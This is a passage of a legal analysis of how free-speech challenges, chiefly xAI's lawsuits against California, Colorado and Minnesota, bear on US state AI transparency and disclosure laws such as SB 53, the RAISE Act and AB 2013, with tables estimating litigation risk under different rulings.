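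Summaries of the risks from internal use are somewhat more vulnerable to challenge because they contain predictions. They also may not qualify as commercial speech, since they concern models that a company uses itself, possibly before it sells them. The children's safety assessments were confidential too, and that didn't save them. However, a state that asks whether a model might escape its developer's control isn't asking for an opinion about which speech is harmful.

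New York's confidentiality clause for these summaries appears to cite the wrong section, 1421 instead of 1422. The legislature should make this easy correction, because a company that fears its summary will be published has more reason to sue.

#### Basic facts about each model

Every frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

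These items are easier to defend than most of AB 2013 because they describe an available product without revealing how the company made it. Restrictions on use are also terms of the transaction, which fits the narrower wording in *X Corp.* If xAI persuaded the panel that only an offer counts as commercial speech, strict scrutiny would still apply to much of the report. But companies already publish most of these facts to attract customers, so few would have a reason to sue.

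#### The safety framework

The framework is a company policy in which a large developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Under *X Corp.*, a requirement to disclose the policy is easier to defend than a requirement to disclose the company's reasons for it.

New York's text is more open to challenge than California's. In a California summary, a company can say that it limits access to model weights and regularly reviews permissions. New York's phrase "in detail" could require much more, including reasons for choosing one safeguard over another. New York also lets its new regulator add reporting and publication requirements by rule, and companies will need to test those rules separately when they appear.

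The 30-day rule is the weakest part of all three laws. If Larkfield raises the score at which a model needs extra safeguards, it must publish the new threshold and justify the change. The rule therefore makes Larkfield disclose its reasons for a policy as well as facts about it. In *X Corp.*, the court objected to making a platform "reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues", as quoted in an account by AEI, a Washington think tank. California can reply that raising a test threshold is an engineering decision. That will often be true, but less so if Larkfield raised it because its executives think warnings about AI are exaggerated.

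All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could cover an article in which a chief executive dismisses fears about AI. The ban doesn't compel speech, so xAI's appeal doesn't address it directly. But the panel's definition of commercial speech would still matter, because states have far more power to punish misleading advertisements than misleading arguments about public policy.

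#### Illinois' published audit

Illinois requires large developers to publish a redacted auditor's report and a high-level summary of its findings. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe any serious departures from the law. A developer may therefore have to post criticism it disagrees with on its own website.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped California from making an electric utility include a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes. A challenger could compare that newsletter to the audit Illinois makes companies publish. Illinois has a good answer, because public companies have long had to publish their financial auditors' opinions. The state could also avoid most of the problem by publishing the audit on a government website.

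### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment like a climate-risk report?

Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their frameworks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

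#### The case that it is

SB 261, the climate-risk law, failed partly because it required what Morrison Foerster calls "predictive judgments about uncertain future conditions". Whether someone will use a chatbot to help release a virus is also an uncertain future condition, and it depends partly on criminals the developer doesn't know, much as Scope 3 emissions depend on other businesses.

The subject is also politically contested. Some researchers think AI could cause human extinction, while others see such warnings as a distraction or a marketing tactic. A developer who holds the second view would still have to analyze its product using the legislature's definition of catastrophe, much as the platforms in *X Corp.* had to use the state's categories.

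A challenger could also argue that catastrophic risk is only weakly related to any sale, because the likely victims aren't the customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help has little personal interest in whether it might help a stranger attack a power grid. AB 2013 is easier to defend on this point, because a law firm choosing a model may worry about its own copyright risk.

#### The case that it isn't

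California can respond that SB 53 requires developers to summarize work they have already done on their own products. The developer designs the tests, chooses the thresholds and writes the summary, and it can conclude that the danger is negligible. Like a Scope 1 or 2 emissions report, the summary doesn't have to endorse the state's policy.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe is also more concrete than the contested categories in *X Corp.*, such as disinformation, because people rarely disagree about whether an incident killed more than 50 people.

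Car crash tests are a helpful comparison because their results are facts about the car, even though they are useful for what might happen later. A disclosure requirement may also be upheld even if it doesn't directly benefit the buyer. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld a mercury label on lamps that was meant to keep mercury out of the environment, and so protected many people who had never bought the lamps. New York can rely on that decision to defend the RAISE Act.

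#### Dividing the assessment

A single assessment can contain both kinds of speech. The table shows statements that Larkfield might publish about a new model.

| Statement | Closer comparison |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 71% of our 400 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Trained biologists averaged 48%." | Scopes 1 and 2, because it reports a past measurement of Larkfield's own product |
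| "An outside evaluator repeated the test and got a similar result." | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| "Our framework requires extra safeguards above 60%, so we added a filter." | Mostly Scopes 1 and 2, although choosing 60% took judgment |
| "We think the remaining risk of a mass-casualty attack is low." | SB 261, because it predicts what other people will do |
| "The medical benefits justify that risk." | SB 261, because it is a value judgment |

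SB 53 clearly covers the first two statements. It probably covers the third, since developers must disclose the steps they took under their frameworks. The fourth is less certain, because a developer could argue that test scores are the "results" of an assessment, while California could argue that a risk assessment has to reach a conclusion about risk. The law does not require the fifth.

A court that wanted to uphold the provision could read "results" to mean test results, not a forecast. The published assessment would then be closer to product data. If the developer must also publish a judgment about how likely a catastrophe is, the comparison to SB 261 is stronger, and a Ninth Circuit panel could easily apply strict scrutiny to that requirement.

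#### Why public safety changes the argument

California's interest in SB 53 is stronger than its interest in informing consumers through AB 2013. SB 53's findings list AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks, and preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest under any test.

But a compelling interest doesn't turn an opinion into commercial speech. Nor is it enough to satisfy strict scrutiny. WilmerHale notes that the climate majority found Scope 3 reporting too poorly tailored even if the state's interests were compelling. California would have to explain why three less restrictive options wouldn't work:

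- **Voluntary publication.** The legislature found that major developers already publish frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The first half of that finding helps a challenger, and the second half helps the state.
- **Confidential reports.** California already accepts these for risks from internal use. It would need to show that publication adds something, for example because independent researchers can find mistakes that a small state office would miss.
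- **Direct regulation.** The state could require particular tests and safeguards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" compared with SB 1047, a broader safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Developers may prefer a duty to publish, but a judge could still consider direct regulation less restrictive of speech.

California's other problem is proving that publication prevents catastrophes. Researchers can't study this the way they studied emissions reports, because AI catastrophes are rare by definition. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the federal government's predictions about terrorism without hard proof, but it was deferring to the federal government on national security. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court found California's evidence that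 violent video games harm children too weak to satisfy strict scrutiny.

SB 53's risk summaries would therefore be more likely than AB 2013 to survive strict scrutiny, but they would still be in serious danger of failing. Either side could use xAI's conduct as evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a frontier AI framework that xAI published on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Its publication suggests that the burden is tolerable, but also that voluntary publication may be a realistic alternative to a mandate.

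### Training-data bills, labels, chatbots and Colorado

#### Training-data bills in other states

In 2025, legislators in New York (A6578) and Washington State (HB 1168) introduced bills modeled on AB 2013. Only Washington is in the Ninth Circuit. The analysis of AB 2013's twelve items applies to any bill that copies them, and so do the drafting problems. If enacted, such a bill could face the same takings claim if it doesn't allow redaction, and the same vagueness claim if it leaves "dataset" undefined. Sponsors often amend these bills, so a company should check the latest version before relying on the comparison.

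#### AI-content labels

California's SB 942 applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The legislature postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden marker in AI-generated images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system, and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free tool that detects the company's markers.

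The detection tool requirement is mostly a duty to act. The marker contains facts that nobody disputes, and the state wants to keep people from mistaking synthetic media for real recordings, which is close to *Zauderer*'s original purpose of stopping deception. The visible label is even easier to defend because the user chooses whether to include it.

The weakness is that an AI-generated image may not be commercial speech. If someone uses the system to make a political cartoon, the hidden marker becomes part of a political message. Under xAI's definition of commercial speech, a challenger could ask for strict scrutiny. The state would still have a better case than it has for AB 2013, because a marker that most viewers never see does little to change the cartoonist's message.

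#### Chatbot notices

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to provide something like a human relationship. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. New York has had a similar notice requirement for AI companions since November 2025.

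The notice "You are talking to an AI" is factual, short and directly connected to the product, and it prevents an obvious deception. If xAI won broadly, requirements to give this notice would be among the last that courts struck down, although the provider of a free service might argue that no transaction is taking place.

SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This warning is more vulnerable because it expresses a judgment about suitability and the state supplies most of the wording. Evidence of harm to particular groups of children would help California show that the warning is factual.

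From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports contain numbers and go to an agency with a clear reason to want them, so this requirement is much safer from legal challenge than the suitability warning.

#### Colorado's disclosure duties

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which regulates "high-risk" systems, those that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI sued over the Colorado act on 9 April 2026, according to an editor's note on Simpson's article. The act had already been postponed and was then due to take effect on 30 June. The comparison below covers the 2024 act, so companies should check whether the legislature has changed it since.

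The act required a developer to publish a statement about how it managed foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This requirement has almost every feature that weakens a state's defense, since the statement is public, involves predictions, and concerns a politically divisive subject. A state could more easily defend requiring a company to describe completed bias tests than requiring it to explain its approach to discrimination.

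Developers also had to give business customers a high-level summary of their training data and information about the system's limitations. Those documents accompany a product that someone is buying or using, so they are much more like commercial speech. The act also protected trade secrets. Notices telling people that an AI system had helped reject their application were even safer from challenge, because they gave the person directly affected a fact about the transaction.

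### Exposure under three outcomes

The table applies the method to three possible rulings. In a broad xAI win, the panel holds in a published opinion that speech is commercial only if it proposes a transaction. In a narrow xAI win, the company wins because of trade secrets, vagueness or a few of AB 2013's items. In a California win, the panel holds that the summaries are commercial speech and that the law probably survives review. The climate-disclosure ruling stands in all three cases.

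| Provision | Broad xAI win | Narrow xAI win | California win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, whistleblower and other duties to act | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Confidential incident reports | Low | Low | Very low |
| Confidential summaries of internal risks | Medium | Low | Low |
| Basic facts about a frontier model | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Published catastrophic-risk test results | High | Low | Low |
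| Published conclusions about catastrophic risk | High | Medium | Medium |
| Published safety frameworks | High | Medium, especially in New York | Low to medium |
| Justifications for changing a framework | High | Medium | Medium |
| Illinois' published audit | High | Low | Medium |
| Training-data laws copied from AB 2013 | High | High if they copy the defect that decided the case | Low |
| SB 942's hidden markers | Medium | Low | Low |
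| Notices that a chatbot is AI | Medium | Very low | Very low |
| SB 243's suitability warning | High | Low | Medium |
| Colorado's public statement on discrimination risk (2024 act) | High | Medium | Medium |
| Colorado's documents for business customers (2024 act) | Medium | Low | Low |

These are estimates of legal risk, and a high rating doesn't mean a court would automatically strike down a provision. For New York, Illinois and Colorado, the estimates also assume that judges there would find the Ninth Circuit's reasoning persuasive.

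Several ratings stay at medium even if California wins. A decision upholding factual summaries of training data would not overrule *X Corp.* or the part of the climate-disclosure ruling that rejected SB 261, so companies could still challenge laws that require them to publish predictions and reasons.

### What drafters can change

A legislature could make five changes before the Ninth Circuit rules that would make a disclosure law easier to defend, but each would reduce what the public learns or have some other drawback.

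A law could require only facts, such as the names of the tests a developer ran, the scores, the dates and the safeguards it added. If the developer changed its framework, the law could require the old text, the new text and the date of the change, but no justification. The public would then lose the developer's explanation of whether the model is safe enough to release. Most readers, unlike a biologist, would need that explanation to interpret a score of 71% on a virology test.

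**Allowing redaction** answers much of the takings claim. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" but warns that they may undercut transparency. The developer initially decides what counts as secret, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't provide for routine inspection. Illinois does better by giving the auditor access to unredacted material under security rules.

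Before passing a bill, legislators could state the purpose of each required disclosure, put the evidence for it in the bill's official record, and drop items that nobody needs, such as AB 2013's dates of first use. This takes time, and it favors information whose value is already known. Researchers may not discover why a fact matters until companies start publishing it.

**A state can have companies send sensitive information to an agency.** The agency can keep details confidential and publish its own findings, which avoids putting the state's message on the company's website, but the public learns less and learns it later. California's emergency office must produce its first incident report at the start of 2027, New York's regulator a year after that and Illinois' agency by January 2029. All three reports must anonymize and aggregate the incidents, so a reader might learn that four serious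 incidents occurred but not which companies had them. The agency also needs staff who can understand the reports it receives.

Drafters can make a law's provisions severable, so that the rest survives if a court rejects one part. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do this, but AB 2013 has no such clause. The surviving law may still require too little to be useful. Without the risk summaries, an SB 53 model report could consist of a contact address, a release date, a list of languages and some rules for users. Drafters could add a fallback clause requiring developers to send the summaries to an agency if a court blocks their publication. That would preserve the government's access, but independent researchers and the public would no longer see them.

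## Other lawsuits against state AI rules

xAI sued three states over AI laws in seven months: California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July. The Colorado lawsuit matters most for transparency laws because it also attacks disclosure duties. But Colorado repealed the law in May, so the duties from its 2024 act that the previous section assessed will never take effect. The case remains open, and xAI can amend it to challenge the replacement.

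### The Colorado case

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser both wanted to change the act. Polis had signed it with "reservations", and Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 without rewriting it.

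xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April, 82 days before the new start date. The table lists the six claims from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Colorado has never had to answer them, so the last column gives replies it could make.

| Claim | xAI's argument | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech: the duty to prevent discrimination | xAI would have to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views | The law regulates decisions about jobs and loans, which are conduct |
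| Free speech: disclosures | xAI would have to describe its own practices using the state's contested definition of discrimination | The documents tell customers useful facts about a product |
| Regulation outside the state | The law protects Colorado residents wherever they are | It covers only developers that do business in Colorado |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Changing a national product costs far more than any local benefit is worth | Courts rarely strike down a law on this ground if it treats local and outside companies alike |
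| Vagueness | Nobody can tell what "historical discrimination" includes | The attorney general can define terms by rule |
| Equal protection | The law exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity | The exemption covers only efforts to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants |

The third claim relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts also read as a limit on state laws. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok in a medical decision. The example shows how far the law could reach, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would forbid every state law with large effects in other states. xAI relies on a footnote in that decision about companies with "no connection" to the regulating state. That description fits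 xAI poorly because it has business customers and many registered users in Colorado.

#### The disclosure claim

The act required developers to publish a statement on discrimination risk, provide documents to business customers, and notify the attorney general if their systems had probably caused discrimination. xAI makes the same arguments about commercial speech and *Zauderer* as in California.

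The arguments are stronger in Colorado. A developer must use the legislature's definition to report its "algorithmic discrimination", whereas it can state when it collected a dataset without accepting a theory of fairness. Researchers also disagree about how to measure bias. The Ninth Circuit objected to a similar requirement in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

Some of xAI's arguments in Colorado would help California defend AB 2013. xAI says the Colorado disclosures aren't commercial speech partly because they describe its practices rather than a particular product, but a training-data summary does refer to a product. The company also contrasts the Colorado disclosures with ones that courts have accepted as purely factual, including calorie counts and country-of-origin labels on meat. Much of what AB 2013 requires resembles those origin labels. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the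 meat labels under *Zauderer* even though the government wasn't trying to correct deception, while xAI wants to limit that test to cases where it is.

xAI also proposes that Colorado test the models itself and publish the results. That is a realistic alternative for bias, because anyone can give a chatbot a thousand résumés and compare its answers. It would work much less well for training data, which is hard to identify from the finished model.

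#### The Justice Department's theory

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. It was the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had no discretion to refuse, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public.

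The department didn't adopt xAI's speech claims. Its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, argues that the act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI." In the department's reasoning, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants must watch for outcomes that differ by race or sex. If it finds a difference, it risks liability even though no court has found anything unlawful. The safest response is to adjust the system until the groups' results look more alike, which means treating people differently because of their race or sex. The state would therefore be pushing companies into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the state to practice.

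The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the exemption for programs that promote diversity. That exemption is easier to challenge because it explicitly separates permitted from forbidden discrimination. The broader theory is harder to reconcile with *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed housing claims based on unequal effects, though it warned against remedies that amount to quotas. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differences, so the state could argue that it was enforcing existing discrimination law.

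None of this would help xAI against AB 2013, which doesn't classify anyone by race or sex. The department also couldn't use the 1964 act to join the California case, because xAI makes no equal-protection claim there.

#### The pause

The parties then agreed to stop. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an arrangement with three main terms:

- Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement action over violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in the same legislative session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
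- xAI must file that request, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules.
- All other deadlines are suspended.

Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 15 December 2026. xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to file. If the judge ruled on 1 June, Weiser could never pursue violations that occurred on or before 15 June. This would protect xAI better than an ordinary preliminary injunction, which might not rule out later penalties.

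Weiser consented to the order, so it isn't a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) describes the order as barring enforcement without mentioning his consent, which makes it sound more like a victory for xAI than it was. The Miami Herald reported that a spokesman for Weiser declined to comment on the allegations.

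The order's text isn't limited to violations by xAI, so other companies could argue that it protects them too. Relying on it would be risky. In October Weiser's office told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they came into compliance, which suggests the office expects to enforce the new law against at least some companies.

#### The replacement law

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued. Holland & Knight (2026) says the change followed months of legal and political pressure. The lawsuit was part of that pressure but didn't start the rewrite, since a working group convened by the governor had published a revised framework before xAI went to court.

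The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it instead requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. People can ask for the personal data used about them and correct mistakes. The National Law Review concludes that many of xAI's claims are now moot, meaning a court has nothing left to decide. The equal-protection claims are the clearest example because they challenged the discrimination duty and its exemption.

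A challenge to a disclosure requirement could survive, but it would be weaker. A notice that a bank used software to evaluate a loan application gives the applicant a fact about a transaction and doesn't depend on a contested definition of fairness. Documentation that developers must give their business customers is also close to commercial speech. xAI would do better to challenge any rule that requires predictions or value judgments.

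Those rules are late. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser's office proposed a first draft in August and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. It held a hearing on a revised draft on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. He argued that a promise of restraint doesn't bind anyone who makes enforcement decisions later.

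On 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). As of 16 November, the court docket showed no injunction request from xAI and no activity since April except a lawyer's withdrawal. The next step is the final rules, which start xAI's 28-day period.

### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about four months before xAI sued Colorado. He wanted a single, light national policy for AI in place of what the order called a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order gave several agencies work to do:

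- The Justice Department had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules.
- The Commerce Department had to identify burdensome state laws. These included laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.
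- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers had to propose legislation to Congress.

The passage on disclosures matches xAI's main argument against AB 2013 but gives it no legal force, because judges decide what the First Amendment means. The order asks officials to find disclosure laws that may be unconstitutional, but it doesn't say that all of them are.

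The order cited Colorado's law as an example of excessive regulation and said it might make models produce false results. When the Justice Department joined xAI's case, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg considers the intervention consistent with the order and with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026.

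In July the administration issued a proposal that targeted the ideology of state AI laws and still singled out Colorado's act, which had been repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota. No Justice Department brief has appeared in public coverage of the AB 2013 appeal, although that case directly concerns the disclosures described in the order. The department will have to address closely related questions if the Solicitor General gives the Supreme Court his views on the Oregon drug-price case.

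#### How preemption differs from a First Amendment claim

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, but federal law can also preempt a state law when a company can't obey both. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state laws through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. An executive order alone can't cancel AB 2013, because the president can't make preemptive law on his own.

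A successful preemption claim blocks only state regulation, but a successful First Amendment claim can also prevent Congress from regulating. If Congress prohibited states from requiring training-data summaries, AB 2013 would be unenforceable even if it were consistent with the First Amendment, though a later Congress could allow such laws again. If the Supreme Court instead held that the First Amendment forbids compulsory summaries, Congress couldn't require them either. A broad win for xAI could therefore endanger both state disclosure laws and any national standard meant to replace them.

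Congress hasn't passed a general ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. Two House members, one from each party, have since drafted a narrower plan, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead.

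That wording would threaten the three frontier-model laws. It could also cover AB 2013, although California could argue that a summary informs customers about a finished product. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI would be safer, since it concerns how people use a model. The proposal is only a draft and doesn't excuse anyone from complying with these laws.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

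xAI's third lawsuit concerns a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create realistic images of a person's intimate parts from a photograph that doesn't show them. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban is a content-based restriction on speech and covers too much lawful material, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

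On 31 July the judge refused xAI an emergency order, reasoning that its delay of nearly three months after the law was signed suggested the harm wasn't immediate. The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI, Constantin (2026) reported on 20 August in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day to the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota.

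The judge didn't decide whether the ban was probably constitutional, so the ruling offers no useful guidance on free speech. Not all critics of xAI think the law is sound. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law has real problems because legislators didn't tailor it narrowly, while accepting that readers may dislike both Musk and nudify apps.

The decision shows how delay can hurt a company that challenges a disclosure law. A developer that waited until late December to challenge New York's amended RAISE Act would have delayed nine months, and New York courts also treat delay as evidence that harm isn't urgent. xAI waited 15 months after California's governor signed AB 2013, although Judge Bernal denied its request for an injunction for other reasons.

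### Earlier rulings on labels, warnings and reports

Several older cases show how judges treat required statements about AI or online services. Challengers have won many of these cases, but usually against laws that differ significantly from AB 2013.

#### Election deepfakes in California

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content and allowed parodies only if they carried a label. In videos, the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, finding that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen of Kohls' video. He left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content. In August 2025 he struck down AB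 2839 under the First Amendment.

X Corp. joined a challenge to a companion law, AB 2655, which made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. Judge Mendez struck that law down too in August 2025, but because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act preempted it. Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Because he ruled on that basis, Mendez didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech rights.

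Neither ruling helps xAI much. AB 2839 required a government message inside political speech, whereas a training-data summary appears on its own page. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, but a summary is the developer's own statement.

#### Health warnings in Colorado and Texas

A 2024 Colorado law required social media companies to warn users under 18 about the effects of heavy use. In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado granted the trade group NetChoice a preliminary injunction against the law in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. xAI cites the ruling to argue that strict scrutiny applies when a state makes companies describe the risks of their services, and that *Zauderer* applies only to commercial speech. The ruling comes from the same court as xAI's Colorado case, but it doesn't bind Judge Domenico.

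xAI also borrows a definition of "uncontroversial" from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in New Orleans blocked health warnings that Texas required on pornographic websites. Under that definition, the truth of a statement must not be in good-faith dispute, and the statement must not be an integral part of a live political or moral debate. The Supreme Court upheld the law's age checks in 2025 but didn't restore the warnings.

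Most of AB 2013 satisfies this definition. For example, nobody argues in good faith about when a developer started using a dataset. Only the copyright item concerns an ongoing debate. These rulings are more dangerous for laws that require a company to describe its product as harmful, such as California's suitability warning for companion chatbots.

#### Platform reports in New York

In June 2025, X Corp. sued over New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which makes large social media companies report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The act closely resembles the California requirements that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but that decision isn't binding in New York.

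The lawsuits described here don't target SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and coverage of the lawsuits mentions no direct challenge to those laws.

### Which lawsuits would gain from an xAI win

The table assumes that xAI wins its appeal on free speech grounds, in a published opinion holding that speech is commercial only if it proposes a transaction.

| Legal theory | Where challengers have used it | Result or latest step | Would the win help? |
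|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech: compelled disclosure | xAI's second claim in Colorado | Paused since April 2026 | Yes, as persuasive authority, if the new law still asks for contested statements |
| | X Corp. against New York's reporting law | Filed in June 2025 | Yes, also as persuasive authority |
| | NetChoice against Colorado's health warnings | Blocked in November 2025 | Somewhat, but the judge has already applied strict scrutiny |
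| Free speech: limits on content | xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban | Injunction denied; appealed in September 2026 | Very little, because the law bans a tool and doesn't require disclosure |
| | Kohls against AB 2839 | Struck down in August 2025 | Very little, because political parody isn't commercial speech under any definition |
| Equal protection | xAI and the Justice Department in Colorado | Probably moot | No |
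| Commerce Clause | xAI in Colorado | Paused | No |
| Vagueness | xAI in Colorado | Paused, and aimed at words in a repealed law | No |
| Preemption | X Corp. against AB 2655 | Struck down in August 2025 | No |

A takings win in the AB 2013 appeal wouldn't help xAI in Colorado, because xAI made no takings claim there and the state's 2024 act already protected trade secrets.

### Is there a campaign?

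The federal government's actions amount to a campaign against state AI laws. The president announced a policy, singled out Colorado's AI Act and ordered the Justice Department to form a special unit, and the department then joined xAI's lawsuit against the act. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, says the intervention could encourage private companies to challenge other state AI laws. xAI's lawsuit in Minnesota three months later, which the department also backed, offers some support for this.

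The evidence that xAI and the government coordinate their cases is weaker. xAI quotes the December order in its Colorado complaint, but any competent lawyer would have done the same. The two filed matching requests to pause the case on the same day, but Colorado had also agreed to the pause. Their constitutional theories overlap only partly, because the government intervened on equal protection alone.

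The word doesn't fit the AI industry as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published AB 2013 summaries without suing. The US Chamber of Commerce has tried to change Colorado's new law by commenting on draft rules. NetChoice has challenged many state internet laws in court, but mostly over social media and children's safety. All these challengers cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* because it is the best recent precedent for companies that object to disclosures, so similar arguments don't prove coordination.

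xAI and X Corp. do have a pattern of their own, which isn't surprising for two companies under the same owner. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that one could plausibly say xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". That is a fair description of where its legal theory leads. Its conduct is more selective, since it has published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires and training-data summaries under European law.

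### Do the lawsuits delay regulation or enforce the Constitution?

Supporters of state laws say repeated lawsuits can slow ordinary regulation even when the companies lose. States have to pay for the defense, businesses don't know which rules will apply, and legislators may weaken a bill to avoid a fight. Rashkovich calls the cost of the challenges "significant". Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because a disclosure about this year's model may be of little use by the time a court allows it.

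Colorado best supports this argument. Within 18 days, and without winning a ruling, xAI got the state to promise not to enforce its law. The promise also covers a replacement law that xAI had not seen. But the legislature had postponed the original act before xAI sued, and the state's leaders wanted to rewrite it. In California and Minnesota, judges refused xAI's requests and the laws stayed in force. So far, xAI's lawsuits have delayed enforcement only where the state agreed to the delay.

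The challengers answer that courts exist to stop unconstitutional laws, and that companies shouldn't have to break a law to find out whether it is valid. For this reason, the Supreme Court allows lawsuits before enforcement if the threat of enforcement is credible. In Colorado, xAI faced possible penalties of $20,000 per violation. Challengers have also won often enough to show that some of these laws were badly drafted. California settled with X Corp. over the reports it required from platforms, and it lost in the trial court on both of its election deepfake laws.

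Suing early has a disadvantage for companies too, because judges have little evidence about how the law works, as xAI found in the AB 2013 case. A company that waited for a warning letter from the attorney general would have better evidence, but it could risk a penalty before it sued.
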